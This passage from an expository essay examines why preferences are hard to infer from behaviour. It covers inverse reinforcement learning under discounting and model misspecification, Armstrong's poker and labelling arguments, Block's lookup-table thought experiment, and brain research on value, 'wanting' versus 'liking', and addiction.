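where s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and E averages over where the action may lead. By construction, an agent with this reward function and this γ has exactly the values Q, so it behaves as observed. The same is true of every other γ with its own reward function. Someone who turns down a course of treatment may be impatient, or she may not expect much benefit from it.

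Economists handle such problems with an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects the future but has no effect on today's reward. Suppose a treatment gives a person a reward of −6 today and a reward of 10 after a delay, and a clinic can vary the delay. With α = 1, the logarithm of the odds that she accepts is −6 plus the discounted value of the later reward. If γ is 0.8, the log-odds are 2 for a delay of one step, 0.4 for two and −0.88 for three. The first extra step lowers them by 1.6 and the second by 1.28. The second drop divided by the first is 0.8, which is γ, and an observer can calculate it without knowing either reward.

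The same experiment can show that discounting isn't exponential. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the successive drops are 1.67, 0.83 and 0.5, so the ratio of each drop to the one before rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which no single γ can produce.

But this works only if the delay leaves the cost and the benefit unchanged. This exclusion restriction is an assumption about what she values. If she enjoys looking forward to the benefit, a longer wait gives her more pleasure, and the calculation will overstate her patience. We can't rule this out from her choices, since the construction above fits any behaviour with any γ once rewards may vary freely.

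An observer who knows the discount function exactly may still not learn enough to help. For example, suppose two people with k = 1 can each accept or refuse a treatment whose benefit comes one step later.

| | Cost today | Benefit next step | Value with k = 1 | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 10 | −6 + 10/2 = −1 | 4 |
| Second person | 1 | 0 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 | −1 |

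If α is 1, both agents accept 27% of the time, so observing more of their choices wouldn't help us tell them apart. Without the discounting, the first should accept and the second should refuse. A program designed to correct for their impatience therefore couldn't determine from their choices which of them to encourage to accept.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is nearly always possible in tasks that end after a limited number of steps. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in a noisy hyperbolic discounter but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when γ equals the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away, which is ½ in this example. At that γ, both treatments are worth −1, so the two people should do the same thing. The result covers resolute, naive and sophisticated planners, and many discount functions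 besides the hyperbolic one.

They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can be insufficient for such agents. However, the proof applies to one environment at a time. If the clinic delayed the benefit by another step, the treatment would be worth −2.67 to the first person and still −1 to the second, and their choices would begin to differ.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of how people err, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the assumed planner still let the observer infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

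If the observer assumes perfect rationality, no error in that assumption is harmless. Assuming noisy rationality still leads to the right best policies if, in every situation, the real agent takes every action some of the time and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of its other mistakes. This result gives precise support to the common view that noisy rationality is the safer assumption. But the hyperbolic discounter fails the condition, because she takes the worse reward 94% of the time.

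A stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. By that standard, the only harmless error in the noisily rational model is a wrong value of α. In a related model, where the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, the only harmless error is a wrong size for the bonus. In all of these models, a wrong discount factor γ or a wrong account of where actions lead is harmful even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result about discounting, given how casually researchers choose γ. But the results don't distinguish tiny errors from huge ones, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to give nearly correct policies.

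Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of the error. Their first result concerns continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any data set, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose rewards the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

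In the proof, this person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In one example with a single observed action, for some reward functions, the person is vastly more likely than the model assumes to take an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour barely differs from the model, but the observer's inference depends entirely on her behaviour inside it. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to err in such a contrived way.

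Their second result is more encouraging. It assumes that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the rewards. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it doesn't become more likely again when the reward rises further. The expected squared error in the inferred rewards is then at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations she visits, and c measures how strongly the assumption holds. A more accurate model therefore reduces the maximum expected error.

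For a wrong discount factor, they show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, this limit is 80, far too high to be useful in practice. The real error may be much smaller.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments on three small grids, the error in the inferred reward rose more slowly than the difference between model and behaviour, both for short-sighted people and for people who underestimated chance. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed good play would misjudge where they were trying to land. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more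 of the players' real behaviour into the model.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. A reward function that gives 1 for milk and 0 for dark is far, by ordinary distance, from one that gives 100 and 0, but both make the same purchases optimal. Rewards of 0.01 for milk and 0 for dark are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, but they make opposite purchases optimal. Skalse and Abate also object that the analysis assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

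They use a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences such as scale. It is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards. A simple case shows how this might happen. If α is only 0.01, a shopper who values milk 4 more than dark will buy milk just 51% of the time. An error of two percentage points in the model would lead the observer to conclude that she values dark 4 more than milk.

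The two groups' conclusions are consistent. Hong and colleagues show that improving a model usually helps when behaviour responds smoothly to rewards and the data single out one reward function. Skalse and Abate ask what can be guaranteed without those conditions, which is usually closer to the situation of someone observing people. To know that a model is improving, the observer must also compare it with what people would do given their true rewards. Hong and colleagues could do this because they knew where the landing pad was. Without such knowledge, a model that predicts behaviour better may only be moving to another compatible pair, as the unconstrained network of Shah and colleagues did.

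### From biases to internal parts

A claim about a planner concerns only what the agent would do. Two programs can compute the same planner in quite different ways. The claim that an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 could be true of both programs, and it can be true of a person even if nothing in her brain divides by 1 plus the delay.

Besides a discount formula, the planners of Evans and colleagues include beliefs, such as the probability that the noodle shop is open. These beliefs change with what the person sees and combine with her utilities to produce a choice. We can treat them merely as steps in a calculation that gives the right policy. The model is then still a claim about bias, and we can replace it with any other calculation that gives the same results.

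A model of how the agent errs becomes a structural assumption when we claim that one part of the person holds her beliefs and another holds her desires. Beth takes a long walk that ends at the vegetarian cafe. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. If her belief about the shop is a real state of some part of her brain, an observer who could examine that part as she set out could learn which explanation was right, even if both fitted every choice she would ever make.

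## Assuming what the agent's internal parts do

Alice and Bob are playing poker, and Alice has one decision left. She can call (match Bob's bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand). Her two kings and the five shared cards give her a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. If his cards were a random pair from the 45 she can't see, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but Bob has been betting very confidently.

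Alice calls. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two explanations. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. In this hand, whatever serves one aim harms the other equally, so the love reward is the money reward with its sign reversed. (Their text prints the symbol for the money reward in both explanations, but the second should be the love reward.)

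Her call fits both explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann look at the program that might have produced it. They write two.

| | Program I | Program II |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates P_win from | Her cards and the board, using "card_estimate" | Bob's behaviour, using "player_estimate" |
| Calls if | P_win is above 0.5 | P_win is below 0.5 |
| Otherwise | Folds | Folds |
| P_win in this hand | High | Low |
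| Decision in this hand | Call | Call |

Alice's code seems to show what she wants. If she runs Program I, she calls when she expects to win, so she wants the money, but if she runs Program II, she calls when she expects to lose, so she wants Bob.

However, if Bob had been betting timidly, Program I would still have called, but Program II would have folded. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could learn what a human Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. They add that interpreting her actions would already involve many normative assumptions. The blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants* makes the same point with an Alice who wants love but acts in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money. Such an agent is possible, although she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

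We can write a program for her, Program III, by changing two lines of Program I. Program III sets P_win to 1 minus the result of card_estimate and calls if P_win is below 0.5, so it calls and folds in the same cases as Program I. If we trust the names in the code, it describes a woman who wants to lose and who gets the strength of every hand backwards. In this hand she puts her chance of winning at 1 in 990, so she calls.

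If we rename P_win in Program III as P_lose, the calculations stay the same, but the program now describes a woman who correctly works out her chance of losing and calls when it is low, so she wants money. The same change makes the Alice of Program II someone who wants money and thinks Bob bluffs when he looks confident. We can therefore read her motives from the code only if the variable names are accurate, and a human brain has no variable names.

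### Three levels of knowledge

*Learning human preferences* describes three levels of knowledge about an agent, two of which come from system identification, the engineering field of modeling systems from their inputs and outputs. *Black-box* knowledge covers the agent's policy, *white-box* knowledge covers its algorithm, and *structured white-box* knowledge covers the algorithm and a label for each part's role, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selection".

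A commenter under the post explained the difference in terms of source code, and Armstrong accepted the explanation. With black-box knowledge of Alice, we could say what she would do with any cards against any opponent. With white-box knowledge, we could also read her source code, but with a random string in place of every name. We would see that some function takes her cards as input and that the program compares the result with 0.5, but we would not know that the result is a chance of winning. With structured white-box knowledge, we would also have accurate names.

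Full access at one level gives full knowledge at that level. Someone who could run Alice's program on every possible hand could, in principle, write out her whole policy. But they still wouldn't know her algorithm, because Programs I and III have the same policy. Many other programs also share that policy, since we can add useless steps to any algorithm without changing its policy.

Engineers usually choose among such models by how well they suit the purpose. A straight-line fit may be good enough for a rough forecast but useless for calibrating a particle detector. Engineers may also pick a class of models in advance and use the data to choose within it, which is called a *grey-box* approach. Others choose the simplest model, and Armstrong thinks simplicity works very well for this step. He seems right if the aim is to predict behaviour, because any algorithm with the correct policy predicts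 equally well. But the simplest program that plays like Alice may have quite different parts from the one in her head. If we intend to label the parts afterwards, we need to examine her brain or assume that it uses the simplest program.

The step from white-box to structured white-box knowledge is harder. Someone who knows Alice's whole algorithm can already predict her every internal step and action. Different sets of labels lead to the same predictions, so observing Alice can't show which set is right. Yet people seem to have some knowledge of this kind about each other. If a speaker freezes on stage, for example, most of the audience will conclude that she is afraid, though they can't have got the label "fear" from her behaviour alone.

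### Six ways to label three parts

Suppose we open up an agent and find three parts. Parts 1 and 2 receive observations and send their results to part 3, which produces the agent's actions. We want to label one part "beliefs", one "preferences" and one "action selection".

Without some further rule, we could give the agent's internal parts any labels we liked, even "tuna", to use Armstrong's example. He then adds an assumption he calls almost trivial, that observations change both beliefs and preferences, and that both affect action selection. Two of the six ways to assign the labels "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selection" fit this assumption.

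| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Preferences | Action selection | Yes |
| Preferences | Beliefs | Action selection | Yes |
| Beliefs | Action selection | Preferences | No |
| Preferences | Action selection | Beliefs | No |
| Action selection | Beliefs | Preferences | No |
| Action selection | Preferences | Beliefs | No |

Action selection has to receive results from both of the other parts, and only part 3 does. But parts 1 and 2 have the same connections, so we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" between them without breaking the rule.

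We could tell the agent's internal parts apart by their connections if observations had no effect on preferences, as one might expect of an ideal agent. Armstrong keeps the connection from observations to preferences because people are far from ideal. He wants the method to work even if a single neuron runs in an unexpected direction or two parts share some memory.

Swapping the labels can reverse our conclusions about what someone wants. Suppose parts 1 and 2 of the chocolate shopper each assign a number to each bar, and part 3 multiplies the two numbers and picks the bar with the higher product.

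| Bar | Part 1 | Part 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, printed "sweet" | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Dark, printed "sour" | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Milk, plain wrapper | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dark, plain wrapper | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

She buys milk when the wrappers are printed and dark when they are plain. If part 1 holds her beliefs, its numbers may be her estimates of the chance that each bar is a good one, while part 2 records how much she would enjoy a good one. In that case she prefers dark chocolate, and the word "sour" makes her too pessimistic about it. But if part 2 holds her beliefs, its numbers may be how many pieces she expects to find in each bar, while part 1 records how much she enjoys each piece. In that case she really likes chocolate more when the wrapper says "sweet". Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so we can't tell from part 3 which part holds her beliefs, even though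 we know every number in her head.

### Moving the boundaries

We have so far assumed the division into three parts, but an algorithm doesn't come with boundaries or labels. We could reduce "beliefs" and "preferences" to two wires that pass observations on unchanged, and call everything else "action selection". The connections would still fit Armstrong's assumption, but action selection would do all the computation, which makes this almost the same as the indifferent pair. If we instead count nearly the whole agent as "preferences" and leave action selection only to pick the highest or lowest number, we get the greedy or the anti-greedy pair.

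Simplicity favours these divisions because they take very little information to specify. Suppose a million-line program has beliefs in the first block, preferences in the next and action selection in the rest. Marking where each of the first two blocks ends means picking one line in a million, which takes about 20 bits, so the two boundaries take about 40 bits. The division into two wires doesn't need these boundaries, since "everything after the inputs is action selection" describes it well enough. If nothing else differed, the usual simplicity prior would favour the wires by about a trillion to one.

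A commenter objected that specifying boundaries adds little to a program's length and that dividing a program into parts usually makes it simpler. In a hockey game, for example, the teams switch sides for the second period. If we describe each team's aim separately from how it plays, we can account for the switch by changing only the aims. Armstrong replied that the best division for shortening a program is unlikely to be the best one for finding preferences, but agreed that this was worth testing.

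The commenter is surely right that this division can make a program shorter. But someone with white-box knowledge already has the program, and its length is the same whether she labels its parts sensibly or calls nearly all of it "action selection". The hockey example seems more useful as a hint about how to recognise an aim, which is the part of the program that has to change when the teams switch sides.

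### Adding conditions

Armstrong's remedy is to describe beliefs and preferences in more detail, until only something that is clearly a preference could fit the description of one.

We could first require beliefs to last longer than the observations behind them. The shopper still knows where the dark chocolate is after she turns away from the shelf, but a wire stores nothing. We would also need to require that action selection uses what the belief part stores, because otherwise someone could meet the first requirement by attaching an unused memory to the wire. These requirements exclude the two wires, but they don't distinguish beliefs from preferences, since preferences last too.

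Armstrong assumes that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, and this can be used to tell them apart, at least for the shopper. Her part 1 changes with every wrapper while her part 2 stays the same. Under this assumption, part 1 holds her beliefs, so the label misled her.

How fast an internal state changes is not a reliable guide to whether it is a belief or a preference. If we labelled fast-changing states as beliefs and slow-changing ones as preferences, we would call hunger a belief. A man may have no interest in a sandwich at eleven, want one badly at one and feel sick at the thought of another at two, while his belief about where the sandwich shop is may not have changed in ten years. We would also call a lifelong conviction a preference. A woman who has believed since childhood that her late grandmother watches over her may have changed her taste in food, music and friends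 several times since then.

We could reply that the man has always wanted to eat when he is hungry, and that his hunger is only information about his body. That is a reasonable account of hunger, but we can say the same of any preference that seems to change. The label-lover has always wanted whichever bar is labelled "sweet", and she only learns from the wrapper which bar that is. If we allow this reply, the shopper's part 1 could hold her preferences after all.

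Armstrong also suggests comparing how much information observations add to each part, instead of how fast each part changes. This works better for both examples. If hunger has eight levels, recording the current one takes only 3 bits, while recording the man's beliefs about what he saw and heard that morning would take far more. The woman's conviction isn't a problem either, because her beliefs as a whole change constantly even if this one doesn't.

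But we can add up the information in a part only if we know where the part begins and ends. If we look for the division in which observations affect preferences least, a wrong division could meet that criterion better than the correct one, because we could move the man's hunger into his beliefs and the woman's conviction into her preferences. The condition therefore helps us choose between two labels when we already know the boundaries, but it can mislead us if we use it to find them.

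Another possible condition is that beliefs change when they turn out to be wrong. This would help with Alice's variable names. Suppose confident opponents keep turning out to have strong hands. If the program lowers the number it gives to confident opponents each time, the number behaves like an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, so P_win is probably the right name. If the program raises the number, P_lose is the better name.

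This condition works only if Alice learns reasonably well. Suppose she wants money, but each time a confident player beats her, she becomes more certain that the next one is bluffing. Her estimate of her chance of winning then rises when it should fall. Our condition would therefore lead us to treat it as an estimate of her chance of losing. Since she calls when it is high, we would conclude that she wants to lose.

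We might avoid this mistake by looking at the rest of her program. Suppose the faulty estimate is part of a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she thinks about him and which correctly predicts when he will joke or go home. We would then have good reason to treat the estimate as a false belief about Bob. But this assumes she is right about most things, much as other methods assume people choose well most of the time.

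Armstrong also lists some assumptions that apply only to humans, such as that a red face and shouting are signs of anger, and that sudden changes in preferences accompany large personal crises. These have exceptions too. For instance, one bad oyster can put someone off oysters for life without any crisis. He thinks we could use almost any judgement that people make about each other's preferences, as long as we state it explicitly.

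We can roughly estimate how many conditions we might need by counting the possible labelings. If an agent has ten parts and each could have any of three labels, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to label it. If every condition ruled out half of the remaining labelings, 16 conditions would leave about one. With 100 parts, we would need about 159. The real numbers could be larger, because conditions overlap, or smaller, because a good condition can rule out much more than half. The assumption about connections, for example, excluded four of the six possibilities.

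Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few such assumptions would let an algorithm sort the human brain into plausible parts and find the preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not be enough to separate them.

### Preferences that are not a single part

An agent may have no part that we could reasonably label "preferences". One commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggested that preferences might instead be something onlookers calculate from many features of the agent's algorithm, none of which is a preference by itself. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. He added that the best labels for our purposes need not be the ones its programmer would have chosen.

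In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he proposes looking for something smaller. People often imagine a real or hypothetical situation and judge that one outcome in it would be better than another. He calls the imagined situation and the judgement together a *proto-preference*, and assumes that a person's actual preferences are some combination of her proto-preferences. This assumes less about the brain than a diagram with three boxes does, because the proto-preferences don't all have to be in the same place.

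A critic replied that we would still need to know which judgements belong to the person herself. When Alice thinks about how much Bob would enjoy winning, she models Bob in her head, and that model includes the judgement that it would be good for Bob to win. If we counted that judgement among her own proto-preferences, we might conclude that she wants to lose the hand, even though she is only trying to predict his next bet.

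The critic also asked whether reflexes express values. Armstrong doesn't think they do, but he thinks people's attitudes towards their reflexes do. Suppose a man pulls his arm away from a needle and wishes he hadn't, because he wants the vaccine. Armstrong would ignore the movement and count the wish. Most people would probably do the same, but this is another assumption about which parts matter, and we couldn't have learned it by tracing the man's nerves. Despite these objections, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning people's values.

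### Same behaviour, different preferences

If we infer preferences from what people say or regret, two agents with the same policy will always get the same preferences, because they say and regret the same things. If we also use their internal parts, they can get different preferences. Armstrong says in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that his approach gets around the impossibility theorem this way. However, it may seem absurd to claim that two agents want different things if they would do and say the same things in every possible situation.

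In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended a similar claim about intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side's contributions are sensible, then store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

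Block describes a machine that gives a sensible answer to anything anyone types, but only by looking up answers that its programmers thought of in advance. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If so, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Nobody could build this machine. Using a deliberately rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, Block calculates that there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences each, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

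An equivalent machine for Alice would be practical to build. Program I uses only her two cards and the five on the board, which have about 2.8 billion possible combinations. A table listing "call" or "fold" for each would take up about 350 megabytes. It would play exactly like Program I without estimating a chance or comparing two numbers, so we would find no beliefs or preferences inside it.

Block was writing about intelligence, and what he says may not apply to preferences. But he thought philosophers had already shown that desires are more than patterns of behaviour. Suppose a man wants an ice cream. He will take one you offer him only if he realises that it is an ice cream, and not a cone of axle grease offered as a joke, and if he doesn't mind owing you a favour. What he does also depends on his beliefs and his other desires. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can therefore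 lead to the same behaviour, which is why Alice's call had two explanations.

Block calls such arguments decisive for belief, desire and pain. He needed a new argument for intelligence because someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without being intelligent. He later points out that we often rely on mental causes even to describe behaviour. The same movements may be a throw or "a dance to get the ants off", depending on what produced them.

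Block's machine is awkward for some *functionalists*, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, they might say that pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out. They have at least three possible replies, each with a different consequence for Alice.

One option is to accept that only behaviour matters. Block describes functionalists who would say this even if a close friend turned out to have a crowd of tiny people operating his head. On this view, Alice's table and Program III have the same preferences as Program I. Looking inside an agent could still be a quick way to learn its policy, but we would have to infer its preferences from that policy using normative assumptions alone.

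We could also add a condition that excludes the machine. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that an intelligent system must give sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is unclear. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not. Such a condition might exclude Alice's table, but it wouldn't help us choose between Programs I and III, which are about equally efficient.

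Functionalists can also say that a state's causal role includes its effects on other internal states, not just on behaviour. Two agents with the same policy could then want different things because their internal states affect one another differently. This fits functionalists' usual complaint that behaviourism attributes minds to things that don't have them, as Block describes it in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block similarly thinks we can call some symbol-manipulating systems unintelligent because the causal relations among their states don't match those among our mental states.

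This last reply seems the most useful to someone who wants to rely on structural assumptions, because it interprets states by their causes and ignores their names. In Program III, bad cards raise the number named P_win, which is a reason to treat a high value as a belief that Alice will lose. She calls when the number is low, so she would want money, just like the Alice of Program I, and the two programs would differ only in notation. But we would be assuming that people's beliefs usually match their causes, and an Alice who really got every hand backwards would be an exception.

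We also shouldn't require every agent to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument requires only that some kinds of processing don't count as intelligence, and leaves open how many other kinds do. Similarly, we can deny that Alice's table has preferences without claiming that anything with preferences must have three parts connected as ours are supposed to be. But to find out what a particular person wants, we would need to find the states in her brain that play these roles, if any do.

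## Whether brains and artificial agents contain such parts

We could label one part of the chocolate shopper "preferences" because we invented her with such a part, but real agents may not have one that is so easy to identify. Neuroscientists looking for comparable parts in people and animals have found brain activity that rises and falls with how much an individual values an option. They have also found that pursuing something and enjoying it depend on partly different brain systems, so more than one system could be a candidate for the label.

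### Brain activity that follows value

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, asked people to choose between $20 immediately and a larger sum, from $20.25 to $110, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. They used each person's choices in earlier sessions to estimate k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount formula. They then scanned the ten of twelve volunteers whose k stayed stable. According to the formula, these ten people would value $40 in 30 days very differently from one another.

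| Volunteer | k per day | Value now of $40 in 30 days | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 0.0005 | $39.41 | Wait |
| Near the median | 0.0097 | $30.98 | Wait |
| Most impatient | 0.1189 | $8.76 | Take the $20 |

If a brain region represents what an offer is worth to the person, its activity should fall more steeply with delay in an impatient person than in a patient one. Kable and Glimcher found this pattern in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Activity there matched the value calculated from the person's own k better than it matched the sum of money, the delay, the option the person chose, or a value calculated with the same k for everyone.

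Kable and Glimcher call this "unambiguous evidence" that the human brain explicitly represents subjective value. That seems too strong for a correlation in ten people, but many later studies support the same conclusion. *Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) cites three reviews that together cover hundreds of studies and support a single representation of value. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports neurons in monkeys that responded equally to gambles when the animal was indifferent between them.

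Perkins and Rich (2025) complicate this in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. They tracked monkeys' eyes while the monkeys chose between options with several attributes. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that many researchers associate with value, responded to the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. If people's neurons worked this way, a shopper's might respond to the price of a bar while she looked at the price and to its flavour while she looked at the picture. An observer who recorded only those neurons might never find a single value for the whole bar.

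### A signal that includes the errors

Suppose an observer finds such a number and labels it "preferences". He then scans the hyperbolic discounter, who plans to wait for the larger reward but takes the smaller one when it is in front of her. If the signal follows the discounted values, he will conclude that she wanted the larger reward when she made her plan and the smaller one when she abandoned it. This interpretation, in which she never made a mistake, is very similar to the greedy pair, even though it is based on a brain scan.

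Real signals seem to behave like this. Glimcher reports that brain activity in such experiments was "just as intransitive as the subjects". Choices are intransitive when, for example, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. Researchers could work out from the brain measurements how inconsistent a person was.

The brain appears to have one value signal for all rewards, which weakens with delay. One theory instead proposed that an impulsive part of the brain values only immediate rewards, a patient part values later ones too, and people contradict themselves when control passes between the two. An early imaging study seemed to support this theory. It found value-related activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex when a reward was immediate, but not when it was delayed. On that evidence, an observer could have attributed lapses to these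 regions and looked for preferences elsewhere. But later researchers found that the same regions also responded to delayed rewards that were large enough.

Glimcher thinks that many inconsistencies come from the way neurons save energy. A neuron can distinguish only so many levels, so it does best to spend them on the values it is likely to meet. A simplified version of his formula for a neuron's response to one option is

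response = V / (M + sum of V over all the options)

Here V is an option's value before the division, and M reflects the values the person has come to expect. If M is 10, a snack worth 10 offered alone produces a response of 10/20, or 0.5. Offered next to a snack worth 20, it produces a response of 10/40, or 0.25. If M rises to 30 after a run of better snacks, the response to the original snack alone also falls to 0.25.

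People's bids change in a similar way. In one experiment that Glimcher describes, hungry people said how much they would pay for each of 30 snacks. Each person then bid for 300 trials on only their ten favourites or only their ten least favourites. When all 30 snacks came back, people who had been bidding on their favourites offered less than before, and the others offered more. The effect faded over about 45 trials.

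An observer who knew M and the other options could reverse the division and recover V, but he couldn't determine from the formula alone whether V is the person's preference and the division an error. A decent snack may really be less enjoyable after a run of excellent ones, in which case the lower bids reflect what the person wants.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. The psychologist Kent Berridge thought so too, until experiments on rats changed his mind. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how this happened.

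The experiments relied on facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should have stopped licking their lips at sugar. The researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then they gaped at it.

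Berridge concluded that the rats still "liked" sugar but no longer "wanted" it. He puts both words in quotation marks because he means brain processes, which may or may not come with conscious feelings. Conversely, in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), mice with 70% more dopamine than normal between their neurons were keener to get a sweet reward but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

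Suppose we are caring for one of the rats without dopamine and want to give it what it prefers. If its preferences are whatever moves it to act, it has none and we have nothing to give it, but if they are whatever it enjoys, it would prefer sugar water. The experiment identifies the brain systems responsible for the rat's pursuit and its enjoyment, but not which of the two should guide what we give it.

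People have at least one more candidate for such a part, which is the ordinary, cognitive kind of desire, such as a sincere desire to give up a drug. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes this from "wanting". In addiction, a person can "want" a drug without enjoying it or cognitively desiring it. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to reminders of the drug, so that they "want" it more and more without enjoying it more.

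| What we count as the preference | Someone who craves a drug, barely enjoys it and wishes to quit |
|---|---|
| "Wanting" | Strongly prefers to take it |
| "Liking" | Hardly cares |
| Cognitive desire | Prefers not to take it |

People may not notice the difference in themselves. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of the drug too low to feel, or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. An observer would infer indifference from their answers but a preference for cocaine from their behaviour.

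Economists make similar distinctions. Berridge and Aldridge (2008) connect "wanting" with decision utility, the value that drives a choice. Daniel Kahneman and others distinguish this from predicted, experienced and remembered utility. Revealed preference suggests using decision utility, but someone who cares mainly about how people's lives feel to them would presumably use experienced utility.

This may not matter much for most choices. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats the separation of wanting from liking as a departure from the norm, often the result of drugs or other interference with dopamine. A hungry person usually wants food, enjoys it and is glad to have eaten it, so an observer could use whichever of the three was easiest to measure and be right about most meals. But she would be most likely to go wrong with addicts and other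 people whose choices look like mistakes, which is where she most needs to separate wants from errors.

### Addiction as a malfunction

Kőszegi and Rabin looked for mistakes mainly by comparing a person's choices in different situations. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, also appeal to the mechanism behind the choice. Their model assumes that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, that experience makes addicts sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice support all three premises.

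*Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an online outline of their paper, explains that addictive substances interfere with the brain's forecasts of near-future pleasure. Afterwards, a cue can put the addict into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. In our terms, her planner ignores her reward function while she is in the hot mode, just as the planner in the indifferent pair always does. At other times, we can still infer what she wants from her choices.

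This makes a large difference to what an observer infers. Suppose a man smokes on 18 of 20 evenings when his colleagues smoke beside him, and on 1 of 20 evenings when they don't. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with α = 1 and counts all 40 evenings will conclude that he values not smoking only slightly more than smoking, by ln(21/19), or about 0.1. If she excludes the evenings with his colleagues, she will infer a difference of ln 19, or about 2.9, which is a clear preference for not smoking.

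The third premise provides another kind of evidence. If the man takes a longer way home to avoid his colleagues, he may be protecting himself from a mistake he expects to make, as Beth did when she walked around the donut shop. But he may just dislike his colleagues.

Bernheim and Rangel's *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) describes drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue. To apply this distinction, we would have to know which mode someone was in when she made a particular choice. We could look at her surroundings or, in principle, her brain. Their earlier working paper, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), assumes that mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences, which is a structural assumption in almost exactly the sense used here.

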